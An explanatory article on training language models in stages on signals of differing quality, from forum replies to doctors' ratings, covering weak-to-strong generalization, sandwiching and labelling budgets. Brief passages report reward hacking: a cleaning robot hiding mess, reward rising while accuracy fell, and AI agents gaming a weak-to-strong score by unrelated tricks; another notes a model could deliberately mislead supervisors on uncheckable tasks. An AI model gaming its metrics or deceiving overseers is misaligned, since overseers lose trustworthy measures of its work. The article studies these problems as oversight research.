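# Training language models in stages on signals of different quality

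## The five kinds of training signal and why they are combined

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by picking likely continuations. Developers first fit the model to an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining, and then adapt it to a use such as writing software or answering health questions, which is called finetuning. Finetuning needs a training signal, which is information about which outputs are good. The signal can be an example to copy, a judgment of something the model wrote, or a measured result. Signals differ in cost, speed, the mistakes they contain, and the highest performance a model can reach by training on them, so developers seldom rely on only one. They usually train on one signal to a stopping point and then continue on another from the resulting weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model), a method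 called sequential finetuning.

### Imitation and reward

Pretraining works on tokens, the chunks of words into which software cuts a text. As Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far and repeats that step to produce a whole passage. During training, each prediction leads to a small change in the weights that makes the true next token more probable. After billions or trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any kind of text, but this breadth is also a weakness when it is used as an adviser. It might continue a question about chest pain with a cardiologist's reply, a stranger's guess or three more questions, because all of these follow such questions on the web.

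Supervised finetuning (SFT) narrows the range. A developer collects prompts $x$, each with a demonstration $y$ (an output that a person or another model wrote), and adjusts the weights so that each $y$ becomes more probable given its $x$. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

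where $D$ is the collection of pairs, $\theta$ the weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to the demonstration. The logarithm makes improbable demonstrations expensive: one at probability 0.01 costs about 4.6, one at 0.5 about 0.7. Nothing in the formula depends on whether $y$ is any good. A wrong answer in the collection counts just as much as a right one.

In reinforcement learning the model writes the output itself, and a reward $r$ scores it:

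$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

In reinforcement learning, the training procedure samples some answers, looks up their scores, and makes high-scoring answers more probable. SFT also makes particular texts more probable, but somebody else supplies them, while in reinforcement learning the model produces the texts and the reward determines how strongly training raises their probability. Jiang and colleagues show that one can rewrite SFT as reinforcement learning with a reward that is zero unless the output matches the demonstration exactly. Equally sound advice in different words therefore gets a reward of zero, and the reward for an exact match is scaled up to compensate for how rarely one occurs.

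A model trained only by imitation can make a small mistake, end up in a situation that no demonstration covered, and then make further mistakes. Reinforcement learning is hard to start because a reward can only grade what the model already produces. If every sampled answer scores zero, there is nothing to reinforce. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, devotes a chapter to this "cold start". Reinforcement learning also usually requires more computing, data and time, according to Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook on the subject. Training therefore usually begins with imitation, until the model can produce passable answers, and then uses reward to improve them.

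### Five signals for a health-advice model

Suppose a developer wants a model that gives health advice. The cheapest material is an archive of forum replies, in which people without medical training answer each other's questions. Doctors could write answers to the same questions. Doctors could also rate the model's own answers, and training would reward the ones they approve. Lay readers or a smaller model could do the rating for much less money. The developer could also follow up with patients who took the advice and reward the answers that preceded a recovery.

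| Signal | Who supplies it | Relative cost | Delay | Typical error | Highest performance it can teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexpert demonstrations (forum replies) | Members of the public | Very low; much of it exists already | None | Folk remedies, missed warning signs, confident guesses | Roughly the forum writers' level, sometimes higher where the model has better knowledge to draw on |
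| Expert demonstrations (doctors' answers) | Doctors | High | Hours to days | Few false statements, but thin coverage of unusual cases | Roughly the level of the doctors who wrote them |
| Expert approval (doctors' ratings) | Doctors | Fairly high, though rating is usually quicker than writing | Minutes to days | Haste; a taste for familiar practice | The best advice doctors can recognise, which may be better than what they would write |
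| Cheap judgments (lay ratings) | Lay raters or a smaller model | Low | Seconds to hours | Credit for a confident or kindly tone | The best advice that lay raters can tell from worse |
| Outcome signals (patients' recoveries) | Patients, through follow-up | High here; low for something like a software test | Weeks to years here; seconds for a software test | Chance, and causes other than the advice | No limit from human skill; limits from the measure and from what the model happens to try |

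The entries are qualitative. They give a rough ordering for this one example, and none is a measurement.

The last column gives the main reason developers combine signals. A model trained only to imitate doctors tends to end up about as good as the doctors, however many answers they write. Training on ratings can take it further, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. Training on patients' recoveries could in principle take it further still, even to a treatment that every rater would have marked down, but a developer who started there would wait months for results on answers that an untrained model had more or less made up. Training first on signals that are easier to collect makes the model's answers good enough for it to learn from the ones that are harder to collect.

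### What "quality" can mean

People who call one signal better than another may mean different things. One is that its source is more competent. A doctor knows more medicine than a forum poster, but competence depends on the question, and a good surgeon may be a mediocre source on rashes.

Training signals also differ in whether their errors are random or systematic. If each lay rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time and the raters err independently, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 92%. Hiring more raters reduces this kind of random error, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. If most lay raters believe that antibiotics cure colds, adding more of them only makes the wrong verdict look more certain, and a model trained on their ratings will learn the same mistake.

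Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, class errors caused by too little time, attention or care as tractable. They class failures as fundamental when people cannot evaluate a task well even with full information and plenty of time. This distinction is related to the one between random and systematic errors but not quite the same, since a hurried rater may consistently favour long answers. They also warn that human feedback on hard tasks will typically have biases of unknown form, which a developer cannot simply subtract.

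Training signals also differ in how closely they match what the developer wants. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The true objective is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training has to use stand-ins, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These are proxy rewards, which are easily obtained scores that stand in for the judgment or result one cares about. The robot can satisfy both by hiding the mess under the rug.

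Training against a proxy reward often helps at first, because the easy improvements raise both the reward and true quality. Over-optimisation is training past the point where true quality begins to fall. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so anyone tracking only the reward would have thought the run was succeeding. Lay approval of the health model's answers could likewise keep rising as they become warmer and more certain, while the advice gets worse.

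Competence and closeness don't always go together. A doctor who glances at each answer for twenty seconds is competent but gives a rather distant signal. Recovery is close to what the patient wants, but it is a very noisy measure of advice about colds, since nearly everybody recovers from a cold whatever the advice.

### Drawing out what the model already has

A poor signal can sometimes produce a model better than the signal itself, because finetuning can either teach a model something new or get it to use knowledge or skill it already has. The latter is called elicitation.

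Health advice shows the difference. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) points out that a language model has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of debunked research and uninformed social media writing. But nothing leads such a model to produce the sound material instead of the rest. The paper calls a model capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as some finetuning on good examples, makes it perform well, on the assumption that such an intervention could not have supplied the skills.

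Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on a yes-or-no version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. Ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepted, were enough for 92% accuracy. Ten examples cannot teach a model law, chemistry and medicine, so they may do little more than indicate which task it is to perform. Mallen and Belrose caution, however, that OpenAI's earlier training of the model might have made the answers to these questions unusually easy to elicit.

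When training only has to elicit knowledge the model already has, a weak label (a cheap and often wrong label from a nonexpert or a smaller model) may be good enough. One reason, which Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues mention in a post on the forum LessWrong, is that the real structure of the data can be easier for a model to learn than the labeller's particular biases. Researchers who work on weak-to-strong generalization study when this happens. If the model lacks the knowledge, as with a drug that came out after pretraining, laypeople's approval can't supply it, and the developer needs feedback from doctors or data on results.

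### Oversight as a matter of cost

The wider problem is scalable oversight, which researchers define in two ways. Bowman and colleagues mean supervision that stays reliable once models outperform their supervisors. Amodei and colleagues, who set out the problem in 2016, focused on limited resources. They argued that evaluating the true objective on every example takes too many resources, so one should evaluate it occasionally and use an imperfect proxy frequently.

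"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" formalizes learning from scarce rewards as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but researchers judge it on all of them. The baseline is an ordinary algorithm that ignores the unscored attempts, which would learn slowly. The challenge is to use the unscored attempts to learn almost as fast as if every attempt had a score. For instance, the system could learn which easy-to-get observations predict the true reward and when they stop predicting it. As a simple experiment, the paper proposes showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts in a basic control task.

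Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the more central cases of the oversight problem are about cost. People could understand any one of an AI system's actions if they investigated it for long enough, but the system takes too many actions for them to afford this every time, so the flaws they catch depend on the budget per action. He also separates low throughput, where the money does not buy enough labels, from high latency, where the labels arrive too late. Doctors' answers mostly suffer from low throughput, while recoveries suffer from high latency. He notes that training on the model's current outputs works worse when the labels are late.

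If a doctor's answer costs \$50 and a lay rating costs 50 cents, \$10,000 buys 200 answers or 20,000 ratings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a reason not to rely on the 200 answers alone. A little expensive oversight is probably enough to prevent harm in the average case, but it can leave rare failures uncorrected because the situations that cause them don't come up in so few examples. A cheaper AI judge can cover far more situations, but it will be less accurate and typically weaker than the system it oversees, so experts are still needed.

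Cost does not fully explain the quality of a signal. Casper and colleagues hold that people give poor feedback on some tasks however long they take, and on those tasks spending more on the same judges helps little. Shlegeris concedes that some actions are too subtle to judge on any budget, but thinks they matter less for early powerful systems that are not much smarter than people. They disagree about how common such tasks will be. Most health questions seem to be ones where spending more helps, since a doctor with time and a library can usually tell whether an answer is sound.

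### Checking cheap supervision against experts

To judge whether cheap supervision worked, researchers need to know what good supervision would have achieved. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to find out, which she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. The less capable people then try to make the model do the task reliably, without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts grade the result only at the end. For the health model, people without clinical training would try to get sound advice from it without asking a doctor or opening a medical textbook. Doctors would then compare its advice with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. If the attempt falls short, the researchers revise the method and try again. They hope to develop a method that works on the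 first attempt, so that it can be used where no expert is available to grade the result.

In a first, simplified experiment by Bowman and colleagues, ten participants each answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. Five answered exam questions from MMLU, and the other five answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes to answer, which was too little time to read the story. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

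The experiment shows that nonexperts can produce good labels with help, but it did not test whether training on those labels works, because the participants only talked to the model. Bowman and colleagues also left out one person from each group whose unaided score was too high for the design. In the MMLU group, that person scored 84% while the other four averaged 57%, so the competence of "nonexperts" can evidently vary widely even in a group of five.

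Sandwiching makes it possible to put a number on success. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between a baseline and the best attainable result that a method closes:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

Burns and colleagues introduced PGR in 2023 for pairs of models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines the baseline as the score of a small model, the result as the score of a large model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling as the score of the same large model trained on correct labels. With a baseline of 60, a ceiling of 90 and a result of 81, the method has closed 21 of the 30 points between baseline and ceiling, so PGR is 70%. PGR is negative when the result is below the baseline. It is very sensitive to noise when the baseline and ceiling are close. If they are 60 and 62,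 one point of noise in the result moves PGR by 50 percentage points.

A high PGR on one task may not carry over to another. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods on a chat dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that one of the agents' methods improved a full-scale commercial model by only half a point, which is within the noise. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On the mathematics questions, one agent had the strong model always choose the most common answer. Wen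 and colleagues disqualified such entries, which show that PGR, like any other proxy, can be over-optimised.

Sandwiching also assumes that the model is not working against the test. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that a model that deliberately misled its supervisors could behave well on tasks that experts can check and badly on those they can't.

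## Learning from what nonexperts and experts write

Supervised finetuning lowers the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the collected answers, whether they come from a forum or from doctors. Finding the model that would minimize this average helps us understand what a model learns from many writers at once.

### What the loss reproduces

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of demonstrators who give answer $y$ to question $x$. With unlimited data, the average loss on that question is

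$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how much the demonstrators disagree, and training can't change it. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from theirs. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer, including the wrong ones, as often as the demonstrators do.

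Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn, and 60% of the forum's members recommend cool running water, 20% recommend ice and 20% recommend butter. A model with these probabilities has an average loss of about 0.95. A model that recommends water 98% of the time, and ice and butter 1% each, has a loss of about 1.85. It gives much better advice, but training would push it back towards the forum's mixture.

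Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Transcendence*. If all the demonstrators answer the same questions and contribute equally, the model with the lowest loss is their average, and sampling from it never does better than the best demonstrator. On the burn question, a sampled answer is right 60% of the time.

The developer can do better by lowering the temperature, $\tau$, a setting that controls how the trained model picks its answers. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\tau = 0.5$ the model recommends water 82% of the time, and at $\tau = 0.25$ about 98%. As $\tau$ approaches zero, it always gives the most likely answer, which here is right every time. Low temperature thus acts as a vote among the people who wrote the training data, and the right answer doesn't need a majority as long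 as it is more common than each wrong one.

The vote is less exact for long answers because a language model generates one token at a time and people word the same advice in many ways. The most likely next token therefore doesn't always lead to the most common advice.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small language models on written records of Lichess games, limiting each model to players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players blunder in different ways at critical moments, which leaves the sound move as the most common one.

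A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players. Its training games were less varied, at least in positions common enough to compare. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. If that is right, voting removes careless mistakes but can't supply understanding that all the players lack.

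In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) produced a larger effect in an artificial setting. They made up facts about fictional entities, which no model could have seen in pretraining, and simulated sources that each had a random 20% of the facts right. They finetuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on text from 100 such sources, and it answered over 80% of the questions correctly. The simulation drew each source's errors independently, so any particular wrong answer was rare, and the correct answer could still be the most common even though only a fifth of the sources gave it.

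Real forum members often make the same mistakes. Suppose that most of them make the same error on 30% of health questions, such as advising people to tilt the head back to stop a nosebleed, and that the right answer is still the most common on the other 70%. A model that always gives the likeliest answer is then right on only 70% of questions. A larger archive won't help, just as more lay raters wouldn't. Lowering the temperature makes the model less accurate on the questions where most members share an error. If 60% of members share it, sampling at temperature 1 repeats the error 60% of the time, and always taking the likeliest answer repeats it every time.

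### Weak-to-strong generalization

A pretrained model can draw on its own knowledge, so it may outperform even a teacher whose errors are systematic. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test of this, which was run at OpenAI with small models in place of weak human teachers.

A small model was finetuned on correct labels, then used to label new examples for training a larger model, the student. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measured how much the student closed the gap between the small model and a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels. The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with roughly ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

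| Task | What the student predicts | PGR with plain finetuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Yes-or-no answers about ethics, common sense, sentiment and other matters | Above 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
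| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest teachers; sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size, each of which labels data for the next |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies people preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Further training on the text of the replies, without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

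Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, which is odd because a student minimizes its loss by copying its teacher perfectly. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain finetuning should produce such a copy, with a PGR of zero. The gain therefore depends on the student not fitting its labels perfectly. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. On the language datasets, stopping when accuracy peaked would have added about 15 points of PGR compared with training to the end. But finding that peak takes correct labels, so the result shows that students overfit to their teachers' labels without giving a usable way to prevent it.

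The confidence loss works against copying more directly. It trains the student partly on its own predictions:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

CE (cross-entropy) is the SFT loss for a yes-or-no answer, $f$ is the student's probability of "yes", $f_w$ is the teacher's, and $\hat f$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the student's prediction rounds to 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.75 (the highest value in the study), the student's target is $0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.15$, a fairly confident "no". The student can therefore keep its own prediction when the teacher's is uncertain or wrong, but it can also become more confident in its own mistakes. This method did slightly worse than plain finetuning for smaller students.

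A student improves much less on its teacher when the teacher is easy to imitate. When Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by stating the weak label in every prompt, average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 20% to almost nothing. Even with the confidence loss, it fell from around 80% to about 5%. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller students did, perhaps because a small model's errors are hard for a large model to predict. Language models have read so much of what people write that human teachers' mistakes may be easier to predict, and students may therefore copy more of them.

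The results may also overstate how well the method works, because pretraining data probably contained questions much like the test questions. Burns and colleagues checked this with image models pretrained without category labels. A teacher with 56.6% accuracy produced a student with 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so PGR was about 42%. The method can apparently also draw out knowledge that a model has learned only indirectly, at least for images.

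PGR also doesn't account for how good the student was before finetuning. On chess, some students with very weak teachers ended up worse than the same model without finetuning. So a developer who trains a health model on forum replies should compare it with both the forum and the original model given a good prompt.

### Which errors the student inherits

Two teachers with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues corrupted correct labels in several ways while holding the error rate fixed. When they flipped labels at random, the student could ignore much of the noise and often kept improving throughout training, but it soon learned to reproduce the errors when they flipped the labels of the longest prompts instead.

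Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account for linear models, which predict with a weighted sum of fixed features. They divide the teacher's squared error into a part $I$ that the student can represent and so inherits, and a part $F$ that it filters out. In the simplest case,

$$\text{teacher's error} = I + F, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + I$$

where $A$ is the error that the student would make even with correct labels. The student wins only if $F$ is larger than $A$. In one of their examples, weak teachers have an average error of 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. With $A = 2$, for instance, this would happen if the teacher's error split into $I = 1$ and $F = 4$ in the first world and the reverse in the second.

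This also limits what a developer can learn by comparing cheap sources with each other. Li and Cai prove that disagreements between teachers don't reveal an error that all the teachers share. They construct two cases in which all the unlabelled data look the same but the best way to weight the teachers differs. A developer needs some correct labels to tell such cases apart, so even one who relies mainly on the forum has a reason to pay for a few doctors' answers.

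Other theoretical work mostly agrees about what passes from teacher to student. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that in linear regression, a student copies the teacher's error in the directions it learns and suppresses the teacher's noise in the others. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) study small image-style networks. They find that with plentiful data, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training but can then get worse if training continues. Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern in much larger language models.

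Researchers agree less about why the student outperforms the teacher. Most explanations attribute it to an advantage the teacher lacks, such as greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely the student can fit the labels, or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) instead proposes a constraint common to both stages of training, tight enough to exclude the teacher's error but loose enough to preserve the true pattern. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that pretraining is necessary, although its tests on language models mostly concern reward modelling. These explanations could all be partly right, but they come from simplified models, and none can yet predict how far a given language model will surpass the forum posts it learns from.

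In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained student models on labels from weaker teacher models, using 12 model pairs and 15 datasets. They measured how much more often teacher and student agreed than their accuracies would produce by chance. Students gained more on tasks where the two agreed less, which suggests that each had knowledge the other lacked. If so, a student that combined both could beat the same model trained on correct labels, which is usually treated as the ceiling. But Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of more capable models are becoming more alike, so a newer and more accurate AI teacher won't necessarily have more to add.

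Better methods have narrowed the gap between training on weak labels and training on correct ones, though unevenly across tasks, as in Anthropic's study with AI agents. In its survey of earlier research, *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that a gap persists and attributes it partly to systematic mistakes that student models inherit. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows theoretically that training on weak labels gives a biased estimate of the right answer, even if a model refines the labels first.

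### What expert answers add

Doctors' answers are expensive, but a small number may be enough if the model already has the relevant knowledge. Zhou, Liu and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *LIMA* (2023), where they finetuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Three-quarters of the examples came from community websites, so the result supports careful selection as much as expert authorship. A developer might likewise do well by selecting the forum's best replies.

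A small set of examples can teach a model how to answer, but it is a poor way to give the model knowledge it lacks. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), where they trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the resulting models as competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests found that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, fluent style without its accuracy. A weak model trained on doctors' answers could likewise learn to sound like a doctor before it knew enough medicine.

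Expert answers can also damage what the model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, then varied how many unfamiliar ones to include in finetuning. The model learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it did, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before. Stopping training early reduced the harm. A plausible explanation is that such examples train a model to state specifics its own knowledge doesn't support, and it then does the same on other questions.

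For the health model, this suggests training on doctors' answers mainly where the model already has the knowledge and needs to learn how to apply it. Training on an answer that depends on last month's drug trial is riskier, because the model may learn to give conclusions it has no basis for. The developer could put the trial report in the prompt so that the model learns to base its answer on the evidence.

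It also matters which expert answers which question. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can outperform all its sources if they tend to write about what they know. For two sources $a$ and $b$, this requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x)-g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is the quality of source $a$'s answers to question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to $x$ in the training data came from $a$. The better source on a question has to supply more of the answers to it. In their simulations each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, yet the trained model could become highly accurate when there were enough sources and they mostly kept to their own fields. Sending rashes to dermatologists and chest pain to cardiologists should therefore teach more than spreading all the questions evenly among the same doctors. The simulated specialties were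 much neater than medical ones, though, so the size of the benefit in practice is uncertain.

### When many answers are acceptable

A doctor could explain how to treat a burn in thousands of acceptable ways but writes down only one. Even with perfect demonstrations, SFT trains a model to match how often doctors choose each wording, although a patient needs only one good answer. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) ask what a learner can achieve if it aims only to give such an answer.

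The analysis compares two assumptions. The first is that the demonstrator's behaviour is simple, meaning it belongs to a small set $\Pi$ of possible ways of answering. SFT then works well, and its error shrinks roughly as $\log|\Pi|/m$ with $m$ correct demonstrations. But a doctor's habits of phrasing and emphasis are complicated. The second assumption is that the standard of correctness is simple and belongs to a small set $R$ of possible rules, while the doctor may choose among correct answers in any way. When the demonstrations are always correct, this assumption is weaker than the first, and maximising likelihood, as SFT does, can fail under it.

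Suppose the true rule accepts 101 answers to a question and a false rule accepts 100, with only one answer in common. The doctor always writes the common answer. The learner chooses between two models, one for each rule, and each model spreads its probability evenly over the answers its rule accepts. The doctor's answer has probability 1/101 under the true rule's model and 1/100 under the false rule's model. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the false rule's model, and 99% of that model's answers are wrong. More demonstrations don't help, because the doctor keeps writing the same answer.

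Allowing any distribution over acceptable answers doesn't fix this. For example, one rule might accept only "see a doctor today", while another accepts both that and "wait a week". If every demonstration reads "see a doctor today", both rules fit the data perfectly. A model that maximises likelihood may then follow the looser rule on an unseen question and tell the patient to wait.

Joshi and colleagues offer a different learner. In its simplest form it gives every candidate rule a weight of 1 and repeats these steps:

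1. For each new question, it gives the answer with the greatest total weight of rules in favour.
2. It then sees the doctor's answer and discards every rule that rejects it.
3. It doubles the weight of each rule that accepts the doctor's answer but rejects the learner's own, and leaves the rest unchanged.

The learner makes at most $\log_2|R|$ mistakes, even though nobody tells it whether its own answer was right. It chooses the answer with the most weight behind it, so doubling never adds more weight than the learner removes, and the total never rises above the initial $|R|$. The true rule always accepts the doctor's answer, so the learner never discards that rule and doubles its weight with every mistake. After $M$ mistakes, the true rule's weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed $|R|$. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. A simpler learner that takes an unweighted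 vote among the surviving rules can make a number of mistakes proportional to $|R|$.

The result shows that correct demonstrations can contain enough information even when SFT fails to use it, but it doesn't give developers a ready replacement for SFT, because nobody could store a separate weight for every rule a large neural network might represent. SFT also works better in practice than these worst cases suggest, probably because pretraining favours sensible rules over strange ones. The learner is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its demonstrator, so if every doctor recommends an outdated treatment, a learner that matches them perfectly will recommend it too.

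## Dividing a labelling budget between cheap and expert labels

A developer with a fixed budget could buy thousands of labels from laypeople, a few hundred from doctors, or some of each. The best split depends on the size of the budget and the prices of the labels. The main experiment on this problem used yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a proposed answer is correct, because they make it easy to count labels and compare results.

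### Where the next dollar should go

Suppose a weak label costs $c_w$ and an expert label costs $c_s$. A budget $B$ buys any numbers $n_w$ and $n_s$ that satisfy

$$c_w n_w + c_s n_s \le B$$

The developer wants the combination that gives the trained model the highest accuracy, $A(n_w, n_s)$, and should therefore spend each next dollar where it adds more accuracy. A dollar buys $1/c_w$ weak labels or $1/c_s$ expert labels, so expert labels are the better purchase when

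$$\frac{1}{c_s}\frac{\partial A}{\partial n_s} > \frac{1}{c_w}\frac{\partial A}{\partial n_w}$$

Each derivative is the accuracy that one more label of that kind would add. If the best split includes both kinds, the two sides are equal there. If one side is larger at every split, the developer should buy only that side's kind of label.

Nobody knows $A$ in advance, but a rough calculation helps. Suppose that weak labels are right with probability $q$ and that their errors are random. In the standard theory of learning from noisy yes-or-no labels, a weak label is worth roughly $(2q-1)^2$ of a correct one. With $q = 0.7$ that is 0.16, so about six weak labels are worth one expert label. If an expert label costs \$1, weak labels are worth buying at 10 cents, because \$1 buys ten of them, worth about 1.6 expert labels, but not at 50 cents, because \$1 then buys only two, worth about a third of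 an expert label.

This calculation ignores errors that the weak labellers share. These errors limit the accuracy a model can reach by training on weak labels, and each additional weak label adds less as the model approaches that limit. At some point expert labels become the better purchase, even though neither price has changed.

### Weak labels first, expert labels second

Mallen and Belrose measured where that point lies. They took seven text datasets, mostly ones that Burns and colleagues had used to study weak-to-strong generalization, and turned them into yes-or-no questions. The basic method had four steps:

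1. They finetuned Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on 8,000 correct labels. They then used it to label those examples and up to 50,500 new ones. These weak labels stood in for a nonexpert's.
2. They finetuned Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on some of the weak labels.
3. They continued from the resulting weights on different examples with correct labels, which stood in for an expert's.
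4. They tested the final model on new examples, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no".

In both training stages, they set some labels aside for validation, which means checking the model's progress on examples it isn't training on. They stopped a stage after four checks in a row without a meaningful improvement and went back to the best version. The validation labels rightly counted towards the budget, since a developer would have to pay for them too. In the weak stage, the validation labels were also weak, so stopping early needed no expert help but couldn't detect when the model began to learn the weak labeller's systematic mistakes.

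Mallen and Belrose set the price of an expert label at \$1 and tried several prices for weak ones. The dollars are fictitious, and an expert label would cost far more in the cases they have in mind, so only the ratio of the prices matters. The budget excludes the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model, which at \$1 each would have cost about twice the largest budget in the table below. Excluding them makes sense if the small model represents forum members, who learned what they know at their own expense. A developer who trained a small model to do the labelling would have to pay for its training data.

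The table below shows the best splits for this method when weak labels cost 10 cents each. Its last three columns are calculated from the prices and the rounded shares.

| Budget | Accuracy | Best share of weak labels | Weak labels | Expert labels | Money spent on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$65 | 70% | 1.0 | 650 | 0 | 100% |
| \$257 | 77% | 0.9 | about 1,220 | about 135 | about 47% |
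| \$1,025 | 82% | 0.3 | about 420 | about 980 | about 4% |
| \$4,097 | 87% | 0 | 0 | 4,097 | 0% |

The share of labels and the share of money can be very different. At \$257, nine labels in ten are weak, so the average label costs $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$ dollars. The budget buys $257/0.19 \approx 1{,}350$ labels, about 1,220 weak and 135 expert. The weak labels cost \$122, or about 47% of the money. Because the published share of labels is rounded to one decimal place, the true share of the money could be from about 36% to 66%. For a developer copying this result, it means spending roughly half the money on each type of label.

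### The three regimes

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. In the quantity-dominant regime, the budget is too small to buy enough labels of either kind for training to level off, and all the money should go on weak labels. When weak labels cost 10 cents each, this regime extended up to about \$64, which buys either 640 weak labels or 64 expert ones, some of them needed for validation. Many of the weak labels are wrong, but enough are right to improve the model.

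In the mixed regime, from about \$256 to just under \$1,024, the developer can afford enough weak labels for their benefit to level off, but not enough expert labels to train on those alone. The model trains first on weak labels, then on a smaller number of expert labels to correct some of the errors from the weak ones. In the quality-dominant regime, the budget buys enough expert labels to bring the model near its best performance, and weak labels add cost without improving it.

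The boundaries are approximate. Mallen and Belrose set them using an average over five datasets, where using only expert labels was best for budgets of about \$1,024 or more. The table averages accuracy over only three of those datasets, and its best split at \$1,025 still includes 30% weak labels. But those weak labels account for only 4% of the money, so the best way to spend the budget is nearly the same under both averages.

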